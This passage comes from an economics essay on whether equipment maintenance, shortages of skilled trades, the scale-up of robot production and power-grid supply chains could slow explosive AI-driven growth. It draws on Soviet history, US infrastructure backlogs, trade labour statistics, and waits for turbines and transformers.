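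Allen thinks the elasticity only looks low because the Soviet Union invested badly. Japan and the Soviet Union both pushed investment above a third of output, yet by 1989 Japan's output per head was two and a half times the Soviet Union's. In Allen's account, Soviet leaders wasted money re-equipping old factories and opening mines and oilfields in Siberia. The arms race also drew researchers away from civilian industry.

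Steel is the best example. Productivity in Soviet steelmaking rose while planners were building large mills on open sites, and fell once they concentrated on old mills. Studies by Gosplan, the state planning agency, found that adding capacity cost 55% more at an old works, where space was short, than on a new site. Plants in the Russian Republic that received money for reconstruction in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%. Between 1975 and 1985 the steel industry's capital grew by 55%, but its output grew by only 10%.

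Depletion had similar effects elsewhere. Iron miners dug 5 tonnes of rock for each tonne of usable ore in 1977 and 8 tonnes in 1982. In coal mining, capital rose by 62% between 1975 and 1985 while output rose by 4%.

Popov thinks planners spent too little on renewing old plants and Allen thinks they spent too much, but they may disagree less than it seems. Official statistics show the share of investment going to reconstruction rising from 33% in 1980 to 50% in 1989. Popov distrusts these figures because factories weren't retiring much more equipment. But if, as Allen describes, managers used reconstruction money to add machines and workers on crowded sites without scrapping old equipment, that would explain why reconstruction's share rose while retirements barely did.

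### How much of the decline was due to repair

Popov also built a simulation to show that low replacement is enough to end a boom. Its main equation is

rise in output = b × (investment − worn-out capital) × replacement's share of investment

where b is a constant. When replacement gets 10% of investment, growth settles at 8% a year, and when it gets 5%, growth fades to nothing. But the last term makes new capital more productive whenever replacement gets a larger share of the budget, so the simulation assumes much of what it appears to prove. Another version, in which replacement gets half of investment, grows at 31% a year indefinitely from investing a tenth of output. No country has come close to that, so the numbers can only illustrate the mechanism.

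Popov includes that term mainly because workers are scarce. A new factory has to take staff from an old one, which then produces less, while a new machine in an old factory needs no extra workers. With enough robots to staff both factories, most of this effect would disappear. The strongest historical argument about neglected replacement is therefore much weaker for an automated economy than for the Soviet one. Popov's second reason, the cost of moving people and equipment between industries, would still apply to some extent.

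None of these studies isolates the effect of repair. That would require comparing Soviet factories with similar products, staffing and raw materials but different amounts of maintenance. Allen's comparison of industries comes closest, but steelmakers had both older plants and poorer ore than power companies. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, splits overall efficiency into its components and finds large gains in the efficiency of labour until the 1960s and slower gains afterwards. Even a separate measure of capital's efficiency combines broken machines with idle and badly placed ones, so it can't show how much repair mattered.

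On Allen's figures, the Soviet capital stock grew about fifteenfold between 1928 and 1970, excluding the 1940s. That is nearly four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would grow as much in four years. Its machines would have had only four years to wear out, but it would already have used up a great deal of good ore and accessible land. A very fast boom would therefore probably run into the problems Allen describes, which depend on how much an economy has built, before those Popov describes, which depend mostly on how old its equipment is.

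### What American governments have put off

Maintenance backlogs are most visible in places that grow slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tracked these backlogs for more than twenty years. According to GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026), the Defense Department's backlog rose from $137 billion in 2020 to $285 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 11% of the estimated value of the department's 736,000 buildings and other facilities.

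The department uses a model to estimate how much routine maintenance it needs each year, based on the size, type and location of its facilities. It aims to fund 90% of that amount and generally funds about 80%. Underfunding contributed to the backlog, but the yearly shortfalls add up to only part of the increase. The 2025 budget request for maintaining, restoring and modernising facilities was nearly $20 billion. Even if all of that had been routine maintenance funded at 80% of what was needed, the shortfall would come to $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years, compared with a $148 billion rise in the backlog.

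Compounding damage could explain part of the difference, since a small leak that nobody fixes can ruin a roof. Changes in method could also explain some of it, as could higher prices, which make a backlog grow even when nothing else breaks. In GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023), officials at four agencies whose backlogs had grown by more than 80% in five years blamed tight funding, rising costs, and the age and number of their buildings. *Performance Audits of Built Infrastructure* reports that the backlog for all federal buildings rose from $171 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in 2024.

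Estimates of the maintenance backlog at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages offices for other federal agencies, depend heavily on who makes them. GSA reported a backlog of $3.1 billion for 2022, according to FEDweek's *Deferred Maintenance Taking a Toll on Federal Buildings, Says GSA*. In June 2026 it put its maintenance needs at $25.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Federal Building Selloff Faces $26 Billion Repair Hole* (2026). Three months earlier, The Washington Times (2026) had reported an estimate of $50 billion for underused buildings alone. Buildings don't decay fast enough to explain a sixteenfold difference in four years, so most of it must come from what each estimate includes.

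The people who make these estimates also have reasons to prefer high or low ones. The $50 billion figure came from the Public Buildings Reform Board, whose job is to get rid of unneeded federal property, and a large repair bill strengthens the case for selling. GSA's leadership wants to do repairs without waiting for Congress, which must authorise any project above about $4 million. The Defense Department's figure supports its requests for money. GAO has less to gain from a large number, but it relies on the agencies' own data, and it found the Defense Department's repair records generally unreliable for judging how well maintenance works.

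Underfunding and spending rules explain more of these backlogs than staff shortages do. The reform board calculated that for decades GSA had received 0.375% of its buildings' replacement value for repairs each year, while the industry standard is 2–4%. GAO says spending limits set by Congress also make GSA pay for leases, operations and debt before large building projects. But GAO found that the Defense Department has too few maintenance staff to clear its backlog. Remote bases struggle to recruit, private employers compete for the same people, and recent staff cuts and a hiring freeze have worsened the shortage.

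Cheap robot labour would fill those jobs and let a fixed budget pay for more repairs, since wages are much of the cost of a repair. It would not make Congress approve projects sooner. An agency could also respond to cheaper repairs by asking for less money, which would leave the backlog unchanged.

### Roads, transit and the engineers' report card

Outside federal buildings, the best-known American estimate comes from the American Society of Civil Engineers. Its 2025 report card gave the country's infrastructure a C, the highest overall grade since the series began in 1998, and estimated a funding shortfall of $3.7 trillion over ten years. The society's members design and build infrastructure, so they would benefit if governments followed its advice. The estimate also includes improvements and new capacity, so it is much broader than a maintenance backlog.

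The Federal Transit Administration, which gives grants to local bus and rail systems, estimated a transit backlog of about $100 billion in 2018. Its model predicts the condition of vehicles, tracks and stations largely from their age, then adds up the cost of replacing those below a set standard. Age can be a poor guide to whether a particular machine is about to fail, as the North Hyde transformer showed, so the total is more useful for setting budgets than for predicting breakdowns.

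Government statisticians, who aren't seeking money for projects, find a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Measuring Infrastructure in BEA's National Economic Accounts* (Bennett, Kornfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that American infrastructure investment per person, adjusted for inflation, has risen gradually since the early 1980s. A growing share of it only offsets depreciation, so net investment per person has barely risen. Public infrastructure has become noticeably older. In Canada, comparable infrastructure grew younger over the decade before the study, so ageing isn't inevitable in a rich country.

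Bennett and colleagues also estimate that highway maintenance costs about 15% as much as gross investment in highways. They warn that the official depreciation rates for infrastructure are about forty years old and were based on thin evidence from the start. Binder's growth rates are also based on official depreciation figures, but changing those figures would not change the growth rates much.

### New York's subway and Africa's roads

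New York's subway shows how long it can take to recover from neglect. During the city's fiscal crisis in the 1970s, managers cut preventive maintenance to save money. By the early 1980s trains ran only about 7,000 miles between breakdowns, and on a typical morning in January 1981 a third of the cars were out of service. A large investment programme, funded mostly by borrowing and government grants, began in 1982. By the early 2000s trains were running more than 100,000 miles between breakdowns.

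New York's subway deteriorated mainly because it lacked money, and later because of poor management too. Labor was not the main constraint, since the city had plenty of people who could learn to fix trains. Recovery still took well over a decade. Crews had to renew tracks and signals on a railway that ran day and night, much as Soviet managers would have had to stop production to replace machines. Tireless robots would shorten that work but would still need access to the tracks. New York was also losing people in the 1970s, so its subway can't show what neglect would have done to a booming city.

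The best-known estimate of the cost of deferring maintenance comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 1994*, which calculated that $12 billion of timely maintenance on African roads would have saved $45 billion of reconstruction over the previous decade. The bank lends money for roads and was urging governments to reform how they paid for them, so it had an interest in the result. But road engineers are familiar with the pattern. Water gets through small cracks in the surface and destroys the foundation, which costs far more to rebuild than the surface would have cost to seal.

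The countries concerned had enough workers, but their governments lacked money for routine upkeep, and foreign donors were more willing to pay for new roads than for maintaining existing ones. An official could let a road fall apart and then get outside help to rebuild it. Cheap AI labour would do little to change that incentive, although it might reduce the money needed.

The bank's figures also imply an interest rate. Skipping $12 billion of maintenance and paying $45 billion ten years later is like borrowing at 14% a year, or at 30% if the payment comes due after five years. As with repainting a steel bridge, putting off the work is a bad deal at 3% growth but a good one for an economy that doubles every year. The calculation leaves out the costs of damaged vehicles and slower journeys, which drivers pay instead of the road budget. On a busy route, those costs could easily make deferral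 a bad deal even for the fast-growing economy.

### What would settle the question

The cases so far fit the view that poor maintenance mostly hurts economies after they slow down. But national growth rates alone could hide a real limit, because a country that might have grown at 18% with better repair would still look impressive at 15%. Records from individual plants and railways during a boom are more useful, especially those that show how long machines were broken and why they stayed broken.

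There would be convincing evidence that upkeep slows growth if an industry with full order books and money to invest had expanded more slowly because it lacked mechanics or spare parts. The evidence would be stronger if similar firms that maintained their equipment better had grown faster at the same time. If breakdowns took up a smaller share of working time as growth sped up, because more of the machines were new, that would count heavily against this view.

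Chinese power stations between 2004 and 2007 would be a good test, since hundreds of similar plants opened within a few years and operators record their outages. The American railways of the 1940s would be another, since they carried twice the traffic on ageing equipment and the industry counted the locomotives and freight cars waiting for repair.

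## Skilled trades and the robots that might replace them

People still do almost all the work of wiring factories, fitting pipes and repairing machines. Until robots can do it, the number of trained workers limits how fast an economy can build and how much equipment it can maintain and keep running. A short wait for capable robots would only delay explosive growth, but a wait of several decades would mean slower growth for most of this century.

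### How many skilled workers there are

The United States had about 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Most electricians learn the trade in a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. The table adds four trades from the bureau's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*; *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*; *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers*; and *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. The pay figures for welders and mechanics come from *The State of U.S. Manufacturing Wages* (2026), a report by the staffing firm Amtec based on the bureau's data.

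| Trade | Jobs | Projected growth over ten years | Median pay, May 2025 | Rise in pay since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 9% | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Machinery mechanics and millwrights | 538,300 | 13% | $64,520 (mechanics only) | 1.2% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 504,500 | 4% | $63,800 | 1.3% |
| Welders | 457,300 | 2% | $53,750 | 5.4% |
| Line workers | 127,400 | 7% | $95,320 | 3.0% |
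| All workers | – | 3% | $50,980 | 3.0% |

Line workers, who put up and mend power lines, take three or four years to qualify. Welders can start after a technical course and several months of training on the job. Technicians who install and repair electrical and electronic equipment are a smaller group, with a median wage of $74,490 and about 8,900 openings a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median age of electricians in the bureau's household survey has been in the low forties in recent years, about the same as for all workers.

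Most recruitment in these trades only replaces workers who leave. The bureau expects 72,700 openings for electricians a year, but only about 7,600 of them from job growth. The other openings come from electricians retiring or changing occupation, about 8% of the workforce each year. If employers took on twice as many newcomers, the workforce would grow by roughly 10% in the first year. But the newcomers would need at least four years to qualify, and in four years an economy that doubled annually would become sixteen times larger.

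Australia trains electricians in much the same way, usually over four years. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, estimated in 2023 that the country would need 32,000 more electricians by 2030 to build its clean energy system. It has also listed electricians as in short supply, largely because employers struggle to fill vacancies.

### Whether wages show a shortage

Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade group, forecast that the construction industry would need to attract 439,000 extra workers in 2025. The forecast is based on expected construction spending, not a count of vacancies. Official figures show that about 3% of construction jobs were vacant in mid-2025, compared with more than 4% across the economy.

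If employers were competing for too few workers, pay in the trades should have risen faster than other pay. In the year to May 2025, only welders' pay did. Electricians earned 26% more than the median worker in May 2024 and 24% more a year later. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*, the median wage for pipefitters and plumbers was $28.79 an hour. By May 2025 it had risen less than 7%, to about $30.70, while prices had risen about 19%.

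The wage data could miss part of a shortage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the survey excludes overtime pay and the self-employed and combines responses from three years. An electrician working seventy-hour weeks at a data centre would look no better paid than one working forty. A wave of new apprentices on low pay would pull the median down even if every experienced electrician got a raise.

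Still, falling real pay is hard to reconcile with a severe national shortage. Some places or specialities may be short of workers, and line workers' high pay suggests a lasting scarcity of people who can work safely with high voltages at great heights. But we can't learn much from current wages about a boom in which demand for electricians multiplied within a few years. Some of the extra workers would be office workers displaced by AI. In Körding and Marinescu's wage model in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, that movement eventually pushes down pay for physical work.

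### Why repair is harder to automate than assembly

On an assembly line, the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times a day. Engineers can design the part, fixture and robot together, and a robot that fails on one part can try again on the next. A repair, however, starts with an unknown fault in an installed machine, often with other equipment in the way.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that electrical work in new buildings is often simpler than maintenance in existing ones, because the wiring is easier to reach. Maintenance electricians first have to find the problem, using instruments such as voltmeters, thermal scanners and cable testers. AI may be able to interpret those readings long before a robot can get behind the panel and replace the faulty part.

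The careers publisher Vault draws a similar distinction for welding. It says that construction and repair work is less routine than factory work, and that automation is unlikely to affect it much. About 61% of American welders work in manufacturing, so robots could take over most welding jobs and still be unable to do repairs such as mending a cracked pipe in an old refinery.

AI that learned only from videos of skilled workers would also miss some of what guides them by touch. A fingertip can detect a step of a thousandth of an inch between two metal surfaces, which a video would not show, and machinists use such sensations to diagnose problems. Workers could wear gloves with sensors, but companies would have to collect that data deliberately, whereas the text used to train chatbots already existed.

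Old buildings and machines often differ from their drawings because decades of owners have moved cables and swapped parts. A robot would need to notice the differences, work out what the last electrician did and avoid making things worse. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the job. If a repair takes fifty steps and a robot completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it finishes about 60% of jobs without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95% without one. Robots that can recognise and undo their mistakes would do better, but some mistakes, such as cutting a live cable, can't be undone.

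Awkward repairs should become less of a problem as an economy expands, because most equipment would soon be new, and builders could give it wide access panels and accurate digital drawings for robot mechanics. Such repairs are therefore more likely to delay explosive growth than to hold it back permanently, although the first robot factories would still depend on today's power lines and water mains.

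### Robots at work so far

The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW car factory in South Carolina, running for more than 1,250 hours over about eleven months. The company aimed to place over 99% of parts correctly in each shift. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often.

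Those are good results for a humanoid robot, but loading parts is close to the ideal case for automation. The running time is also short, only slightly more than the six weeks of round-the-clock work in which Binder expects a robot to pay for itself. So the trial can't show whether robots would survive years of continuous use.

Since 2024, the Japanese railway company JR West has used a truck-mounted robot to maintain structures above its tracks. The robot has two large arms that can trim branches or hold a paintbrush. A worker in the cab still makes the decisions and guides the arms, wearing goggles that show the view from the robot's cameras. The machine keeps people off ladders, and the company expected it to reduce the number of workers needed for these jobs by about 30%.

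Neither case comes close to showing a robot that can arrive at an unfamiliar building, find a fault and repair it unaided. A convincing test would be to give robots hundreds of ordinary repair orders in ordinary buildings and record how many they finished, how often people had to step in and how many repairs failed within a year.

How often robots break down also matters, especially while people still repair them. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot runs 8,000 hours a year and needs one hour of human repair for every hundred hours of work. Ten million robots would then need 800 million hours of repair a year, or 400,000 full-time mechanics. That is about three-quarters of the number of machinery mechanics and millwrights in the United States. If each robot needed one repair hour per thousand hours of work, 40,000 mechanics would be enough.

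### AI guidance for less-skilled workers

AI could make people better at manual work before robots can replace them. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and give advice. The AI would also coordinate people on complicated projects and use the recordings to improve whole factories. They estimate that such guidance, together with a larger manual workforce, could raise physical output about tenfold.

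The estimate multiplies three gains. The right-hand column uses more cautious assumptions:

| Gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Combined | About 10 times | About 3 times |

In studies of individual workers, the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Doubling average output would therefore mean bringing everyone up to the level of the very best. AI might push workers beyond that level, though this is more plausible for planning and diagnosis than for lifting and fastening.

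Better organisation offers the largest gain, but also the least certain one. Davidson and Hadshar report that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Binder estimates a much smaller lead for good factories and assumes that AI could close only part of the gap. The best firms may also owe some of their lead to hiring the best workers. If so, multiplying the gain from better organisation by the gain from better workers counts part of that lead twice.

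The last doubling comes from office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old work. But doubling the workforce without adding tools or buildings would less than double output. If labour and equipment are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output would rise by only a third.

Davidson and Hadshar call their analysis a rough research note. Even a threefold rise would be enormous, but a rise of either threefold or tenfold would be a one-time gain. Growth would average 30% a year if a tenfold rise took just under nine years or a threefold rise took about four. After that, growth would depend on robots or something else that people could keep adding.

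Direct evidence on AI guidance in physical work is thin. In a demonstration that General Electric publicised in 2017, a technician wired a wind turbine's control box using the company's normal process, then did it again 34% faster with instructions displayed in a headset. But the test involved only one technician, practice may explain some of the gain, and the headset showed instructions rather than an AI's judgement. The evidence is better for office work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support workers by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices. Those gains may not carry over to physical repair, because a novice who knows which bolt to loosen may still be unable to loosen it.

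The obvious trial is to have novices and experienced mechanics repair the same randomly chosen faults, with and without AI help. If novices with AI help matched the mechanics after a few weeks, the supply of repair workers could expand far faster than apprenticeships allow. Governments would also have to change some rules, since most American states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence.

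### How fast factories could make robots

Even if engineers solved these problems, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates current output and how quickly it could grow.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
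| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The current growth rate for humanoid robots may be unreliable, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Earlier surges in demand suggest what would happen if robots suddenly became useful. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and by 180% a year during it, so the yearly multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8. In the most comparable cases, this multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

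New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China when speed matters most, and usually more than two years in Western countries. Converting a Western car plant could take 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. It would take 40,000 construction workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, which is manageable compared with the millions of people already in the trades.

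The tightest component limit comes from precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière assume that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers buy the entire supply. That is still 30 times current output. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

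Reducers don't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. An estimate based only on past surges was higher, at 10–30 million.

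These forecasts are less encouraging for repair than for warehouse work, because they assume robots without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. The plausible range of 5–10 million robots would then fall to roughly 2–3 million. Fingers also need smaller reducers than other joints, and existing factories may be poorly equipped to make them.

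Even so, the five American trades in the table above employ only about 2.4 million people. Buyers would probably send robots first to wherever a shortage of skilled labour was holding up the most production, so a few million capable robots could quickly relieve a bottleneck in the trades. For repair, the robots' skill is therefore a bigger uncertainty than the number factories can make.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and leave out the later stage, when robots build robots. Davidson and Hadshar examine that stage, starting with a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night as well as a very productive person. It does work worth about $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would have to build new factories and recover the cost within one doubling instead of over ten years. This would lengthen the doubling time to one or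 two years, though cheaper AI designers and managers might bring it back to about one year.

Forethought also uses learning curves, which measure how much costs fall as total production grows. Based on other industries, it estimates that the number of robots might have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. That estimate is plausible for robots but less so for everything around them, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a factory or machine whose cost fell more slowly could hold the others back.

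### The labour share of the AI supply chain

The forum essay *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes the labour share of the AI supply chain as an early indicator of whether AI is becoming less dependent on people. This is the fraction of spending on AI services that ends up as wages anywhere in the chain, from software and chip design to data-centre construction and electricity.

The proposal is based on an analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Between 1600 and 1800, British cities and early industry grew, but a shortage of land held the economy back. Steam power then let coal replace firewood, animal power and other products of the land. According to research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson that the essay describes, population, wages and capital grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. Land would have become much more expensive if the economy had still depended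 on it as heavily. Labour could similarly lose its importance if AI and robots replaced it.

Suppose customers pay $100 for AI services. The AI company spends $15 on wages and $60 on chips, buildings and power, and keeps $25 as profit. If $20 of the $60 goes to wages at its suppliers and their suppliers, labour's share of the $100 is 35%. Researchers could make a first estimate of this share from input-output tables, supplemented by data on chips and data centres, which companies buy as long-lived capital. No serious estimate existed when the essay appeared. But different people could study different parts of the chain, and none would have to predict what future AI could do.

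A low share would matter most if AI services also became most of the economy. In Trammell and Korinek's model, technical progress of 1% a year supports explosive growth only if inputs that nobody can accumulate earn less than about 4% of income. A labour share of 35% would far exceed that limit, and land and other fixed resources would count towards it too.

The indicator could fall even if the work took just as many people. If a chip shortage let suppliers charge more, the $100 of AI services might cost $140 while wages stayed at $35, and the labour share would drop from 35% to 25%. Researchers should therefore also track the hours of labour behind each unit of computing, including the hours that electricians and technicians spend on building and repair.

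Binder's view would gain support if both the labour share and those hours fell steadily towards zero while the AI sector kept growing. If the labour share instead stopped falling, or rose, as computing became cheaper, that would support the weak-link view, because the remaining human tasks would account for a larger share of costs. If most of those hours went on repairs and repair workers' pay was rising faster than other wages, that would be good evidence that maintenance had become the bottleneck.

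## How fast power grids can be expanded and kept working

Trained workers and robots can't do much in a new factory until it has electricity. In Binder's model, utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to scale up, so the first stage of a boom depends on whether electricity supply can double within a few years. American companies that want a lot of new power now wait years for almost everything needed to carry it from the power plant to their sites.

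### The waits between power plant and data centre

A gas-fired plant burns gas in a turbine, which works much like a jet engine and drives a generator. Transformers connect the plant to a long-distance transmission line, and the line to the data centre. Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that cut off faulty equipment, protects each stage. Grid operators must also approve the connections at both ends.

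| Item | Recent wait in the United States | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | Scarce blades and forgings, cautious manufacturers |
| Small gas turbine | 1.5 to 3 years | Scarce blades, full factories |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to 4 years | Full factories, scarce core steel and bushings |
| Switchgear | 10 months | Full factories |
| Long transmission line | Often 10 years or more | Permits |
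| Connecting a power plant | About 5 years | Studies, grid upgrades, speculative requests |
| Connecting a large data centre | Up to 7 years | Too few lines and substations |

These waits overlap, so a developer who orders everything at once waits only as long as the slowest item takes.

The turbine figures come from Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), who spoke to Utility Dive (2026) in the spring. The queue has grown since then. Ehsan (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* that in the third quarter of 2026 GE Vernova sold delivery slots for 2032. The company shipped 5 gigawatts (GW) of turbines that quarter (one GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). It had 122 GW under contract, including reservations, up from 62 GW a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). At that quarter's pace, it would need six years to deliver them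 all.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie considers single-crystal blades the turbine industry's worst bottleneck. These blades spin in gas hot enough to melt ordinary metal, and manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal because hot metal tends to fail where crystals meet. Only a handful of suppliers can make them in large numbers. Few forges can make the biggest parts of large turbines either, which is one reason small turbines arrive sooner. Skilled workers are also scarce, both in the factories and among installation contractors.

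The largest transformers also have waits of up to four years, according to PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* describes a mid-2025 survey that found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that power plants need. Manufacturers design and test each large unit individually, so they can't mass-produce them. Scott Dunlop, a company president, writes in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (2026) that the mills making the special steel for transformer cores are at capacity. Bushings, the part that failed at North Hyde, have a two-year wait, according to Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026).

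Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, doubts that there is a transformer shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and he blames long waits on utilities buying only from a few familiar suppliers. Tarver makes money when utilities buy from other suppliers, and his figure leaves out the design work. But if he is even partly right, utilities could shorten the queue by approving more suppliers, without anyone building a factory.

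### Lines and connections

Getting permission for a transmission line usually takes longer than building it. The SunZia line, which runs about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme example. Its developers proposed it in 2006 but didn't start building until 2023, and they expected construction to take about three years. China's State Grid began building a line nearly four times as long in 2016 and had it in full operation in 2019. Materials and engineering allow a much faster pace than American developers manage.

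New power plants wait in a queue to connect to the grid for both physical and administrative reasons. Grid operators study how each plant would affect the network and often require the developer to pay for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its connection request, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Only about 14% of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

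Data centres also have to queue for grid connections. Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centres, told developers in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years. In Texas, connection requests from large users passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice the state's record demand. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, so much of this demand will never appear.

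### Why manufacturers hesitate to expand

Turbine makers have gone through two recent booms that ended badly. Cheap gas set off a rush of American orders in the early 2000s that soon saturated the market. Bill Newsom, head of Mitsubishi Power Americas, said manufacturers were left with cancelled orders, unsold turbines and empty factory space (McDonnell, 2025, *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*). In 2017, when Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, manufacturers worldwide could make about 400 large turbines a year but had sold only about 120 the year before, according to Utility Dive. GE cut 12,000 jobs and expected the market to shrink further in 2018, Turbomachinery Magazine reported.

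Such gluts are likely whenever a product lasts for decades. Suppose the world has 2,000 GW of gas plants that each last forty years. Keeping the fleet at that size takes 50 GW of new turbines a year, and expanding it by 5% a year takes 150 GW, including replacements. If growth stops, orders fall by two-thirds even though the fleet stays the same size. A manufacturer that built enough factories for the boom would then have most of them idle.

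Newsom also suspected that technology companies were ordering turbines they would never need, just to hold a place in the queue. Tim Holt of Siemens Energy told McDonnell that his gut feeling about AI was not enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

That caution has since eased. In early 2025 Mitsubishi planned to raise production by about 30%, but within months it was planning to double production. GE Vernova expects its average order price to be about 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, which gives it more reason to expand. High prices have also drawn another supplier, the Italian firm Ansaldo, back to the American market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

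Forecasts differ on how long the boom in gas turbine demand will last. Siemens Energy's executives think demand could stay high until 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), whereas Wood Mackenzie expects orders to peak in 2026. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, so it would still have orders if AI spending slumped. A manufacturer that was sure demand would double every year would have no reason to limit its expansion. Manufacturers' caution is therefore more likely to delay explosive growth than to slow it once it is under way.

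### What the new factories will add

Manufacturers are now expanding on both sides of the Atlantic and in Asia. The turbine plans below come from Electrical Contractor, and the transformer plans come from POWER Magazine and Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

| Company | Plan | When it adds supply |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | From about 50 large turbines a year to 70–80 | End of 2026 |
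| Mitsubishi | Twice the turbine capacity | By 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | Large-transformer factory in North Carolina | Early 2027 |
| Eaton | Transformer factory in South Carolina | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Large-transformer factory in Virginia | 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | 50% more transformer capacity | 2030 |

Despite these plans, Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects the industry's total turbine capacity to rise by only about 30% by 2030, or roughly 7% a year. This forecast may leave out expansions that were already well advanced, but the increase is tiny compared with the growth of an economy that doubles every year.

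Gas turbines alone would take about fifty years to double the world's electricity supply, even if factories made 30% more of them each year. That increase would raise production from 60–70 GW a year to about 85 GW. Running 85% of the time, one year's turbines would generate about 630 terawatt-hours a year, or 2% of the world's electricity. Solar factories can already make more than 1,100 GW of panels a year, which would generate more than twice as much electricity as those turbines. Yearly solar installations grew about 35-fold between 2010 and 2024, so panel production can expand quickly. But solar power still needs transformers, power lines and some way to supply electricity at night.

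Transformer factories also wait two to four years for the machines they use, according to *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer*, an unsigned article from Energy Storage Wire. If that wait were permanent, then by Binder's formula for building time, an industry that could otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 1 a year would grow at 0.43 with a two-year lag and 0.30 with a four-year lag. It would double every 20 to 28 months, which is far slower than annual doubling but still just fast enough to count as explosive growth. If most of the wait is time spent in a queue, the true lag is shorter and growth would slow less.

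### Keeping the old grid working

More than half of America's distribution transformers (the small ones that serve streets and shops), or about 40 million, are past their expected service life, according to an analysis that POWER Magazine cites. But another report in the same article describes 55% of distribution transformers as over 33 years old and only approaching the end of their lives. Replacing 40 million over twenty years would take two million a year, not counting those needed for new customers. About a decade ago, the Department of Energy estimated that about 70% of transmission lines were more than 25 years old.

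In 2015 CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, published a survey in which about 0.6% of large transformers had a major failure each year. At that rate, a utility with 1,000 of them would lose about six a year. If a replacement takes one year to arrive, about six are missing at any time, but if it takes four years, about 24 are. The utility then has to buy four times as many spares from the same factories that make transformers for new customers, which can make a long queue even longer.

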